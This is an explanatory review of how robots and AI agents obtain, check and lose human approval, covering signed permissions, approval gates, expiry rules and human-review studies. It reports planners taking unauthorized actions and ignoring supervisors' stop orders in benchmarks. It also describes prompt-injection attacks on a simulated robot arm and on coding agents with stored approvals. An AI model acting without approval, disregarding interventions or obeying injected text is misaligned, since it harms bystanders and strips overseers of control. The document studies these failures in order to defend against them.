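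The 72-minute figure deserves little trust, because Haklidir says the weights and threshold need empirical calibration, which nobody has done. If the hospital set the maximum age to 24 hours instead of eight, the three-hour-old consent would score 0.445 and the robot wouldn't ask again. Swapping the weights for irreversibility and vagueness gives 0.435, with the same result. Haklidir suggests starting from the judgement of clinicians, regulators and operators, then adjusting the weights using records of what people said when robots asked again. That seems reasonable, but for now the score mainly shows which factors ought to count.

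Adding the terms also lets low values offset a high one, which calibration might not fix. Suppose a patient has just given the first robot a perfectly clear instruction to do something completely irreversible. Irreversibility contributes 0.4, the chain of one contributes 0.04, and the other terms are zero, so the total is 0.44, just under the threshold. CoRVE therefore needs its separate rule for tier 3 actions, which applies whatever the score, because even a clear and recent instruction can be a mistake.

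The medication example arguably doesn't need a score. CoRVE's first check shows that giving medicine isn't among the actions the patient agreed to. Delegation is also off by default, so unless the patient had switched it on, the nursing robot wasn't authorized to involve the pharmacy robot. A gate that enforced the tuple would refuse at the first handover. The score could be useful for permissions that are formally valid but old or vague, but it would be a mistake to let a low score make up for a missing permission.

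A stricter approach is to let permissions shrink as they pass down the chain but never grow. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, a system for software agents, a delegated permission must keep the same action $a$ and resource $r$, and its number of uses $b$, expiry $e$ and remaining depth of delegation $d$ must satisfy

$$b' \le b, \qquad e' \le e, \qquad d' < d$$

where the primes mark the copy. If robot 7 could delegate, and had one delivery to make by 14:30, it could give robot 9 a permission that ends at 14:20 but not one that ends at 14:40. Because $d$ falls at every step, the chain has to end somewhere. The gate would also need to count uses across all the copies, since otherwise two robots with one use each could make two deliveries.

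These rules control the fields in the record but can't stop robots from interpreting a vague phrase too broadly. Three robots can pass along "daily care" unchanged while each gives it a broader meaning than the last. "Deliver P1 to Station 101" leaves much less room for interpretation, which is a good reason to settle the details before anyone delegates.

Sometimes the worst change comes from another robot's actions rather than from a delegated permission. In another of Haklidir's examples, a factory worker agrees to share a workspace with one robot. That robot messages a logistics robot the worker has never heard of, which reroutes materials and rearranges the area around the worker.

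### Signing the permission

Chepuri and Srivastava have the operator digitally sign the record, because a faulty planner or anyone with access to the robot could edit an ordinary file.

Their software first turns the operator's request into a mission with 13 fields. Most of these match the hospital record. The others include conditions on the robot's state, a policy on how many people must approve, and a nonce (a number the system uses only once). A language model may suggest the entries, but ordinary code checks their format and the operator must confirm them. The operator can't sign "bring the package to the office" until the entries identify one package and one office.

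The software then encodes the mission $M$ as a string of bytes, adds a fixed tag that marks it as a robot mission, computes a hash, and signs the hash with the operator's secret key $sk$:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{Hash}(\text{tag} \,\|\, \text{Encode}(M))\big)$$

The same mission must always produce the same bytes. If one computer wrote the object before the room and another wrote the room before the object, the hashes would differ and a genuine permission would fail the check. The tag stops anyone from reusing a signature the operator made for another kind of document. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and changing "101" to "103" makes the verification fail.

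Before each action, the gate checks that the signature is valid and that the mission hasn't expired, been revoked or been used up. It compares the robot named in the mission with the identity of the hardware it is running on, because anyone on the network could fake a name in a message. It then compares the proposed action with every field in the mission and refuses the action if any field doesn't match. The planner has no key, so it can propose a different station but can't authorize one. Changing the destination requires a new version of the mission with a new signature.

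In 240 trials, two language-model planners proposed 109 actions outside the signed mission, and the gate refused them all, as code that compares fields should. The tests used structured descriptions of actions that no robot or simulator carried out, so they don't show how well the gate would work in a physical environment.

Signatures cannot verify what the robot is physically carrying. The gate checks that the robot proposes to carry P1 and that the mission permits this, but the gripper can still be holding P2 because the camera misread a label. Or the label may be right and the pharmacist may have put the wrong tablets inside. Location errors cause a similar problem. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that if the robot's software places it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate will approve an action in the wrong room.

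A badly written mission can also have a valid signature. In one early test, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission didn't include that condition, so the gate correctly allowed the robot to return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate blocked the same action. A valid signature doesn't establish that the operator read the mission before signing it, either.

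Hospitals deal with some of this through physical checks. The review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* describes a robot called WDBOT that collects medicines and goes round the ward with a nurse. The nurse checks each medicine and confirms on a tablet computer before the patient gets it, which provides evidence of what the robot brought. According to Aethon's *ZenaRx Pharmacy Delivery Robot*, the company's delivery robot opens only with a PIN and a fingerprint, and the fingerprint is evidence of who opened it. For P1, scanning the barcode at both ends would tie the label to the signed record, but someone would still have to look inside the package.

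### Four ways for a permission to end

Designers have put far more work into granting permissions than into ending them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running software agents, found that only 72 dealt with the agent's authority. Almost none had a way for permissions to expire.

The obvious way to make an approval expire is to set a time limit, but choosing its length is difficult. HDP's default is 24 hours, in which a robot making five-minute trips could complete 288 deliveries if nothing else limited it. A sample banking permission in AGENTCAP lasts 30 seconds, which is too short for the robot to get the medicine to the lift. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sets the length by risk. It divides 60 minutes by a weight for each kind of action, so an agent may hold permission to read a file for up to an hour but to change one for only up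 to 20 minutes. A similar rule could give a robot longer to look around a room than to move things in it.

Two computers may also disagree about when time is up. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for agents on supercomputers in which the holder of a permission always gives it up before the controller can offer it to anyone else. Suppose a robot sends a request at 14:00:00, and the controller receives it one second later and grants 30 seconds. The controller counts to 14:00:31. The robot counts from when it sent the request and subtracts a margin of, say, two seconds, so it gives up the permission at 14:00:28.

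A permission can instead end with an event, such as the completion of the job that justified it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built this for coding agents. In one task, the agent gets temporary access to a second file and loses it when the software's tests pass. When agents tried to use such permissions after the job was done, the system refused all 10 attempts. A version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them allowed all 10. This controlled test shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often agents would try this in ordinary use.

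In that system, the planner can't signal that a job has finished, and it can't reopen a finished job by writing that it needs to. A hospital would want the same arrangement. The permission for P1 should end when a nurse scans a badge at Station 101, whatever the planner has written about the delivery.

Limiting how many times an approval can be used is now fairly common for software agents. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) notes that developers specified or built single-use, signed approvals several times in 2025 and 2026. The gate has to keep a record of which approvals the robot has already used, and that record has to survive a restart. If a technician restores a backup made before an approval was used, that approval may become valid again.

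Suppose the ward's computer tells robot 7 to start a delivery, the robot sets off, and its reply never arrives, so the computer sends the order again. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control system for robots, gives each attempt its own identifier. If it receives a second request with the same identifier, it returns the record of the delivery already under way instead of starting another. A deliberate second attempt gets a new identifier and needs its own authorization.

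Even with single-use permissions, someone should monitor how many actions are approved in total. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested 500 requests for financial transfers, each acceptable by itself. A checker that assessed each request separately approved all 500. Another used the same scoring but also considered earlier requests. It approved two on its own, then began referring requests to people, and started refusing them after 11 requests. A hospital might similarly be less concerned about a single delivery of narcotics than about the fifteenth in one afternoon.

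The fourth way is a lease, which ends unless its holder keeps renewing it. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes leases for the company's four-legged robot, Spot. An application acquires a lease to control the robot and keeps sending signals to retain it. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another application may take it. The original holder can recover the lease if it makes contact before another application takes it.

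Spot also gives each new lease a higher number and rejects commands that carry a lower one. If an operator's tablet drops out and another application takes control, a late command from the tablet doesn't interrupt the new owner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that software without this check can go wrong because a command issued before a lease expires may arrive afterward. The check has to happen at the point where the command takes effect, which for a robot is just before it moves.

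A lease establishes only which program controls the robot and that the program is still running. Spot's lease can cover the whole robot or just its arm, gripper or legs, but it doesn't specify medicines or rooms. Software sends the renewals, so they are not evidence that a person still agrees. If a nurse signs the permission for P1 and goes home, the ward's computer will keep renewing the lease all night.

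The next table compares the four limits for the delivery of P1. Each cell shows whether the robot could still go ahead if that limit were the only one.

| What happens | Clock (14:30) | Event (badge scan at Station 101) | Single use | Lease renewed by the ward's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift breaks down and the robot still has P1 at 15:10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P1 arrives at 14:10, and someone resends the order at 14:15 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
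| The ward's computer fails at 14:05 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A doctor cancels the prescription at 14:05 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It makes sense to use all four limits and let the permission end at whichever comes first. With more limits, more permissions will expire for no good reason, so each should include a fallback, such as taking P1 back to the pharmacy. Otherwise, a robot two doors from Station 101 at 14:31 could be stuck in the corridor with a drawer full of medicine. None of these limits is tied to the reason for the delivery, so in the last row's case somebody has to revoke the permission, or the hospital has to link it to the prescription.

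### Old approvals in new situations

An approval with no expiry can seem convenient because people get tired of approving the same thing. Many software agents therefore save the answer. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how eight coding agents store approvals and found that four turn them into rules that allow later actions. The breadth of these rules varies a lot. Goose saves the tool's name, Gemini CLI the main command, Codex the beginning of the full command, and OpenCode the exact command.

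To measure this effect over time, the researchers counted how many actions that would normally need approval went ahead without it after a number of ordinary tasks.

| Agent | What it remembers | After 1 task | After 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Tool name | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Main command | 12% | 84% |
| Codex | Beginning of the command | not given | 12% |
| OpenCode | Exact command | not given | 11% |

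With Goose, one task's worth of approvals was enough to do away with the questions entirely.

They then tested whether stored approvals made agents more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in material they read. They compared agents that had no stored approvals with agents that had built them up over 64 harmless tasks, using 508 cases from a standard benchmark and six families of models. Stored approvals raised the attacks' success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points. The average increase was 24.9 points in live tests of three of the coding agents on 55 cases.

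The models hadn't become any more willing to do harm. For an attack to succeed, the model has to attempt the harmful action, the action has to go through without a question, and it has to have the intended effect. For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, the chances of these were

$$0.408 \times 0.995 \times 0.687 = 0.279$$

Without stored approvals, the first number was not very different, at 0.368, but the second was zero. The change came almost entirely from the gate. Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3 hardly ever attempted the harmful actions, and stored approvals made little or no difference to them.

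Attacks succeeded less often when the agent remembered approvals more precisely. Among the four families of models that the stored approvals clearly affected, attacks succeeded 11% to 35% of the time when the agent remembered only the kind of operation, and 1% to 4% when it remembered the exact resource. Some attacks still succeeded because an identical command can have a different effect once the contents of a file have changed. Tying each approval to the task in which the person gave it brought the rate to zero, but the agent then had to ask again in every new task, which the stored approvals were meant to avoid.

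None of this involved a robot, and there is no reason to expect the percentages to carry over, but the mechanism probably does. Suppose a nurse approves "take the box in drawer 3 to room 12" and the robot remembers the approval. The next day, the drawer holds a different drug and there is a different patient in the room. Checking that the new instruction exactly matches the approved one would not catch either change. A software agent could at least compute a file's hash to find out whether it has changed, but a robot has to look, and may misidentify what it sees.

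Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest recording the facts the person relied on and checking them again before reusing an approval. For the medicine, these would be the patient's identity, the prescription and the package. If any of them has changed, the robot asks for approval again. But a nurse who sends a new package has to enter most of these facts anyway, so reusing the old approval would save perhaps one tap on a screen. Reusing an approval makes more sense for a job like returning the empty linen trolley to the laundry, which is much the same every day and does little harm if the trolley goes to the wrong floor.

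## How is a robot kept from acting without approval?

A signed permission has no effect unless software checks it before the motors move. One option is to add a rule such as "never open the cabinet without the supervisor's approval" to the planner's prompt (the text a language model receives with each task). The other is an approval gate, a separate program that receives each request from the planner and forwards it only if a permission covers it.

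### Why an instruction to the planner isn't enough

Instructing a planner in its prompt to ask for approval makes it more likely to ask, but doesn't remove its ability to act without approval. The model processes the instruction along with the rest of its input, which may include text planted by an attacker. In Helixar's *HDP-P Physical Safety Demo*, Google's Gemma model plans the movements of a simulated arm, and visitors can inject text that makes Gemma request 50 newtons of force at 2 metres per second in an area where people work. When the gate is on, the arm doesn't move, because the injected text can't change the permission that the gate checks requests against. RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots controlled by language models, reportedly cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

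The case against relying on safety prompts is less clear when there is no attacker. In tests reported in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o with a safety prompt approved none of 100 unsafe commands, but it also withheld approval from nearly half of the safe ones. However, the model only had to judge commands in these tests, whereas a planner must also complete a task.

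Keeping rules in the gate also has practical benefits. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that rules scattered through prompts and task code are hard to audit, and that developers have to rework them when the same agent moves from a simulator to a real robot or into a room with people. A rule in the gate stays the same when someone replaces the model.

A gate works only if every command to the motors must pass through it, as in the design by Qin and colleagues. If the planner's program can also send messages straight to the arm's controller, the arm can still move after the gate blocks a request.

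### One request, from proposal to log

Qin and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that has to use its arm to fetch an object from a workspace it shares with people. Suppose the site also requires a person to approve every grasp.

The planner divides the job into driving, finding the object, grasping it and carrying it. It can only name a capability, which is a packaged skill, and fill in the inputs; it can't send motor commands. Each capability has a manifest that the gate can read. The grasping manifest lists what must be true beforehand (the object is visible and the arm is ready), what should be true afterward (the gripper holds the object), the permission needed, a risk level of "medium", and a way to undo the action, "release and retract".

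At the next step, admission, the gate checks that the capability exists, that the site has registered it and that the agent has the necessary permission. It can accept the request, reject it, postpone it or refer it to a supervisor. Driving and finding the object pass unchanged.

The policy check then evaluates the details of the request, such as force, speed, location and the number of retries. It can allow, deny, refer or modify the request. Modifying it saves the planner from starting again. In this case, the check lowers the force and speed of the grasp because people share the room. The person approving the request should see the modified version, or the robot will perform a different grasp from the one they approved.

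The site's settings determine how a person takes part. They may have to approve every action in advance or only high-risk ones. They may also be able to interrupt the robot, take over the controls or review the record later. The interface displays the action, its context, the risk and the reason for the request. In this example, the supervisor approves the grasp and the arm starts to move.

A runtime monitor, which Qin and colleagues call the watcher, follows the robot's sensors, timing and progress. Suppose someone walks up to the robot. The gate pauses the arm and refers the matter to a person, and the arm resumes once the area is clear. If the grip then becomes unstable, a recovery manager returns the arm to an earlier safe position. In other cases, the manager can allow a limited number of retries, switch to a lower-risk mode, end the attempt so that the planner can try something else,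 or call for help. A retry is itself a physical action, so a skill that retried on its own would be acting without a check.

At the end, the log contains the proposal, the slower grasp, the approval, the pause, the recovery and the result. The specification for HDP-P, Helixar's system for checking robot commands, is stricter about timing. It requires the software to write the log entry before sending the command, so there is a record even if the robot crashes mid-movement.

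### A thousand simulated trials

Qin and colleagues tested their design in simulation, using a UR5e industrial arm on a mobile base. Each of the 1,000 trials used one of six capabilities in one of four settings: a relaxed simulation, a restricted real site, a space shared with people, or a test mode with extra logging. In about half the trials, the agent attempted an unauthorized action, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the others, something could go wrong during execution, such as the arm using too much force or a person coming too close.

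The gate blocked 480 of the 499 unauthorized actions (96.2%) and allowed all 501 legitimate ones. The researchers then removed one component at a time.

| Version | Unauthorized actions stopped | Runtime violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 91.4% |
| No human override | 77.6% | 59.2% | 24.3% | 88.9% |
| No policy check | 59.5% | 60.2% | 23.3% | 90.0% |
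| No admission check | 46.8% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 89.4% |
| No watcher | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 91.1% |
| No recovery manager | 96.2% | 59.0% | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| No gate at all | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |

(The versions with a missing component come from a separate set of runs, in which the full system's figures differed by less than a point.)

Removing the human override let more unauthorized actions through because nothing then blocked unapproved high-risk requests. In a further experiment limited to medium- and high-risk requests in the shared space, 34.2% of unapproved requests went ahead without the override, compared with none when it was in place.

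That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the software was designed to wait for approval. The simulation generated approvals at random, with no people involved. The experiment therefore tested whether the gate blocked actions until they were approved, not whether a person would have made the right decision, and a supervisor who approved everything without looking would have produced the same score.

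The 19 unauthorized actions that got through broke rules that depended on context, such as a rule against using a registered capability in a particular setting. Only the policy check could catch those. The 96.2% figure depends on the mix of violations the researchers chose, and a site where most violations depend on context would do worse. No legitimate actions were refused, partly because every action in the simulation was clearly allowed or clearly forbidden. Qin and colleagues expect a real gate to refuse some legitimate actions.

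The watcher's results are much weaker, mainly because of how the researchers simulated it. It detected each violation with a preset probability, its sensitivity, rather than by solving an actual sensor problem. The sensitivity was 0.3 in the relaxed simulation and 0.5 in the test mode, so the watcher missed many violations there by design. A higher sensitivity would have caught more of them but caused more false alarms. The 61.3% therefore mostly reflects the researchers' settings, and it could be too high or too low for a real robot.

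Detection was worst for people coming too close, at 24.2%. The watcher checked for this only when the sensitivity was above 0.7, which happened only in the shared space. Qin and colleagues say about a third of the trials took place there, which means the watcher would have caught about 73% of the intrusions it was checking for. If the four settings were equally common, as the trial design implies, it would have caught about 97%. Either way, the bigger problem is that it didn't check for intrusions in the other three settings. A person who wanders into a restricted area is probably in more danger than one in a shared space, because nobody expects them to be there.

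The watcher missed 38.7% of violations, and when it missed one, the robot could carry on. This explains most of the 22.2% unsafe continuation rate. It isn't clear why that rate is so much lower than the miss rate, but perhaps some of the missed violations didn't count as unsafe in the setting where they happened.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier safe state, succeeded only 54.1% of the time. Some capabilities, such as inspecting an area, have nothing to roll back. For the others, rollback succeeded in 88% to 92% of attempts because the researchers set those odds. On a physical robot, a failed rollback can leave the arm unable to return to a safe position.

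Almost all the delay in an approval comes from the person giving it. In the simulation, the checks before each action took about one microsecond. On a real robot, passing messages between programs would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which is still short compared with an arm's typical control cycle of 1 to 10 milliseconds.

### Checking the permission or checking the danger

HDP-P's gate is simpler because it compares a command with the signed permission and does not try to work out what might go wrong. According to *hdp-physical*, Helixar's Python package for HDP-P, the gate checks the signature, the action's irreversibility class, the target zone, the force and the speed. The demo caps force at 35 newtons and speed at 0.4 metres per second. The injected request exceeds both limits, but the gate refuses it earlier, at the second check, because it is a class 3 action (irreversible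 and harmful), which the permission prohibits.

Under the specification, a class 2 action needs confirmation from the person who issued the permission, and a class 3 action needs explicit permission and independent confirmation from a second authorized person. If nobody answers in time, the robot must make a safe stop.

These checks are weak because they rely on the planner's own figures for force and speed. In the demo, Gemma writes the zone, force and speed into its request, and the gate compares them with the limits. If Gemma wrote 5 newtons and the arm pressed with 50, the checks would still pass, so the arm's controller needs its own force limit. The demo also doesn't check the model's fingerprint, which the specification requires the gate to compare with the running software.

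A gate can check a signature even when the robot loses its network connection, for example in a lift, because Helixar's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, the protocol underneath HDP-P, requires only a public key and a session identifier to verify a permission. But while offline, the gate can't find out whether someone has cancelled the permission. Helixar has published a demonstration but no error rates, and HDP is still an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal rather than a standard.

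SafeGate, by Obi and colleagues, examines a command for danger before the planner starts work. A language model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, first in the command alone, then in the surroundings, and finally in the system's information about the person it serves. Software matches each hazard to a template that a person has written in advance. SafeGate then applies fixed rules. It rejects the command if it finds a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, asks a person if important information is missing or no template fits the hazard, and otherwise authorizes the command.

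In SafeGate, an authorized command comes with a task safety contract, which has three kinds of condition. A guard must hold before a particular action. For the sample command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the robot might have to confirm that the daughter is old enough before handing over the cup. An invariant must hold throughout the task, such as keeping the cup upright. An abort condition stops the robot at once, for example if a toddler comes within reach of the cup. SafeGate checks the whole plan against the contract before the robot moves, then checks the conditions again around each action. After a violation, it refuses every further action, so the planner can't bypass the halt by proposing a different one.

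The researchers built a benchmark of 230 commands and used it to compare SafeGate with two prompted language models and two constraint-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard.

| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a safety prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
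| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Has no way to ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Has no way to ask |

SafeGate did best overall, but the last column matters most for human approval, and the prompted models did much better on it. The right response to an ambiguous command was to ask, but SafeGate decided on more than 70% of ambiguous commands without asking. RoboGuard's 39% also differs greatly from the under 2.5% that Or cites. The tests were different, and the gap is probably because RoboGuard's rules didn't cover many of the dangers in this benchmark.

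SafeGate blocked every task in 30 simulated household scenarios, while SELP let 15 through and RoboGuard let 28 through. But all 30 tasks were hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's result. Obi and colleagues give only a qualitative account of SafeGate on a physical robot.

The two designs could work together. HDP-P can establish that a nurse authorized a delivery, but not what is in the cup. SafeGate takes the coffee and the child into account, but it doesn't check whether the person giving the command had the right to give it.

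### Does the robot respond when a person intervenes?

Most robot benchmarks measure whether the robot finishes its task, so a robot that ignores its supervisor can get full marks. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot looking for a mug that is hidden from view. The robot needs a supervisor's approval to open a cabinet where the mug might be. One planner opens the cabinet without approval and finds the mug. Another asks, waits 1.2 seconds for approval, and then opens the cabinet and finds the mug.

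The benchmark ran four planners through 125 scenarios in simulated homes. In the scenarios with restricted capabilities, 34% of the actions chosen by a planner built only to complete tasks were unauthorized. With a gate, the same planner chose no unauthorized actions, but its task success fell from 100% to 84%. A planner modelled on SayCan, an earlier system that scores actions by how feasible they are, had no gate, and 4.7% of its choices were unauthorized. Its low rate was mostly luck, because it gave low scores to unfamiliar skills, and those were often the restricted ones.

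In another 25 scenarios, a supervisor intervened partway through to stop the robot, change its limits or end a series of actions. The benchmark measured whether the planner detected the intervention, obeyed it, responded quickly and kept its record of the task consistent. The planner with a gate detected and obeyed every intervention. A planner that writes its own control code detected 56% and obeyed 40%, and the other two planners detected none.

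Some of the remaining scores are misleading. The two planners that ignored every intervention got a perfect response time of zero because they never responded, and all four planners got full marks for consistency. Task success was 52% for the planner with a gate and 92% to 100% for the others, but a robot often shouldn't finish its task if it obeys an order to stop.

The benchmark also includes cases with no perfect outcome. In some, a reviewer takes too long to answer, so the robot has to treat the request as denied and loses points for the delay. This scoring seems fair, since not acting is the cautious choice but leaves the job undone.

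### When the gate can't judge the action

All of these gates need a request to check, and a monolithic vision-language-action model may never produce a separate "grasp" or "open cabinet" request. For such models, Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the movement itself, such as by capping the hand's speed or keeping it inside a boundary. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, they propose putting an external checker and a log around models like RT-2 and π0. A boundary would keep the hand out of a forbidden area, but a speed limit wouldn't stop it from reaching for the box next to the approved medicine. A planner that calls named skills, each with a learned model inside, gives the gate separate requests to check.

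Even when a request is clear, the rules may be wrong. Qin and colleagues suggest that robotics engineers and safety officers write the rules or derive them from safety standards, then test them in simulation before relaxing any limits. SafeGate's researchers created its first templates. If the system finds a hazard with no template, it asks the user to create one. This is better than guessing, but the user may not be the best person to write a safety rule.

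A correct rule can also fail because the robot has an outdated picture of the room. In one version of Or's warehouse example, an old map makes an aisle look clear. The instruction is harmless and the speed is within limits, so the other checks pass and the robot drives into danger. A more cautious gate would allow an action $a$ only if

$$\max_{s \in \mathcal{U}} \max_k c_k(a,s) \le 0$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ contains every state of the world that the evidence leaves open, and $c_k(a,s)$ is positive if the action would break rule $k$ in state $s$. Suppose the robot, which needs 0.95 metres to stop, measures 1.1 metres of clear floor, but the measurement could be wrong by 0.3 metres. An ordinary check would let it go. The cautious check uses 0.8 metres and stops it. This still won't help if the robot underestimates its own uncertainty.

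Some dangers also arise too quickly for the gate to stop. HDP-P checks commands at the planning level, every 10 to 100 milliseconds, and its specification rules out checking in the much faster motor-control loop. At the demo's limit of 0.4 metres per second, an arm can move 4 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. Reflexes such as collision avoidance therefore have to stay in the controller.

### If the gate itself fails

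If the gate crashes, the robot can either stop acting (fail closed) or continue without checks (fail open). Qin and colleagues chose to fail closed, while acknowledging that this can cause other failures when time matters. Failing closed is the right default for a robot that hasn't started moving, because the worst likely result is a late delivery. If the gate failed open, anyone who could crash it could bypass the checks.

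Blocking all of a robot's actions can be dangerous when it is halfway through one, such as lifting a resident out of the bath. SafeGate's permanent halt has this problem, since a robot that stops because a toddler came too close may still be holding hot coffee.

A better arrangement blocks new actions but lets the controller bring the robot to a safe state, using a short routine that people have approved in advance and that runs without the gate. A watchdog, a timer that expires if the gate stops sending signals, could start the routine. HDP-P's specification calls for something similar when an approver doesn't answer, because withholding confirmation could otherwise leave the robot stuck indefinitely. The specification also requires the emergency stop to work independently of the authorization software.

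The routine for abandoning a skill has to suit the robot's situation as well as the skill. "Release and retract" is a sensible way to abandon a grasp while the object is still on the bench, but it could injure someone if the robot is holding the object over their foot.

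## Do people catch bad plans before approving them?

Making a robot wait for a person's approval helps only if the person notices when a plan is bad. The evidence comes from a few real cases and from experiments, most of which studied pilots, screeners and programmers rather than people who supervise robots. Reviewers seem to do well when they have time, expertise and a view of the scene that the planner lacked, but they miss many problems when they get a short question in the middle of other work.

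### A slow review on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the laboratory that runs the rover, describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude placed the waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Human drivers normally do this, and usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

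Claude worked from orbital photographs and slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and then criticized and revised its draft.

The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a spacecraft reports about itself. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

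The engineers also reviewed the route themselves. They had ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen, and these gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor. They therefore split the route more precisely at that point. Anthropic describes the changes as minor. (JPL states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which doesn't quite fit with this.)

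An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never escaped. A signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could have stopped Perseverance in time if the plan had been bad.

Even so, the engineers didn't approve every metre of the path. The rover's AutoNav software steered around obstacles between waypoints, and JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover choosing among several possible paths. That drive took two and a half hours, at an average speed of about 100 metres an hour.

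This is about as good as human review gets, but the evidence covers only two drives, and both accounts come from organizations that took part. Nobody tested the engineers on a route with hidden errors, so we can't tell how many they would have missed. It is also unclear whether Claude's original route would have failed. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve their route-planning time, which is fine as long as they don't spend less time on review.

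### A one-word answer in Austin

A much quicker human check went wrong in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident, which the US National Transportation Safety Board may still revise.

Just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus. The robotaxi sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

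The agent was answering a question of fact, not approving anything, but the answer had the same effect as an approval. It was daylight and the weather was clear, but the NTSB hasn't published what the agent could see, how long they looked or why they answered as they did. The picture may have been poor or late, the agent may have misread the question, or the passing cars may have made it look as if the bus wasn't loading, and each of these problems would need a different fix.

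In the earlier calculation about a robot clearing out a fridge, a reviewer who misses a mistake lets the robot do what it would have done anyway. In Austin, however, the car had already stopped, and the wrong answer got it moving again. Waiting would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. A sensible rule for such cases would require more evidence to go than to stay. For example, the car could stay stopped unless the person's answer and its own sensor readings both indicate that the signals are off. But a car that misreads a parked bus might then block the road for a long time.

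The NTSB's investigation is still open. CBS News reported in January that it could take 12 to 14 months (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), so the final report may not come until early 2027. The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk 1370 (*NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

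Waymo recalled its cars over a software fault that could make them pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has since opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished fixing the fault. The regulator hasn't yet determined the causes, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and remote agents shouldn't be blamed for all of the incidents. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

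### What pilots missed

Neither case shows how often reviewers fail. To measure that, researchers have to plant errors and count how many people find them, as Olson and Sarter did with 30 airline pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents and received instructions, called clearances, from air traffic control. The aircraft's automation then proposed to carry them out. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance had incompatible goals or because the automation implemented a sound clearance badly.

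The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse when the fault lay in the implementation, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. These trained professionals faced a problem on every descent, far more often than in ordinary flying, so they may have been more alert than usual.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, suggests that pilots can miss unexpected automated actions because they tend to check particular instruments to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. They may notice if an expected action doesn't happen, but an extra action may not show on any instrument they check. For example, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often needs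 a new descent. If the pilot is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those restrictions, but pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them.

The same thing could easily happen with a robot. Suppose someone tells it to clear the table, and it plans to put the plates in the dishwasher and the unopened letters in the recycling. If the person checks only that the plan includes the plates and then approves it, they have also approved throwing away the letters.

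Automation can also make people worse reviewers by doing the preparation for them. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which a system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their current one, and when the aircraft climbed, they were slow to correct it or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the altitude by hand presumably makes pilots think about it.

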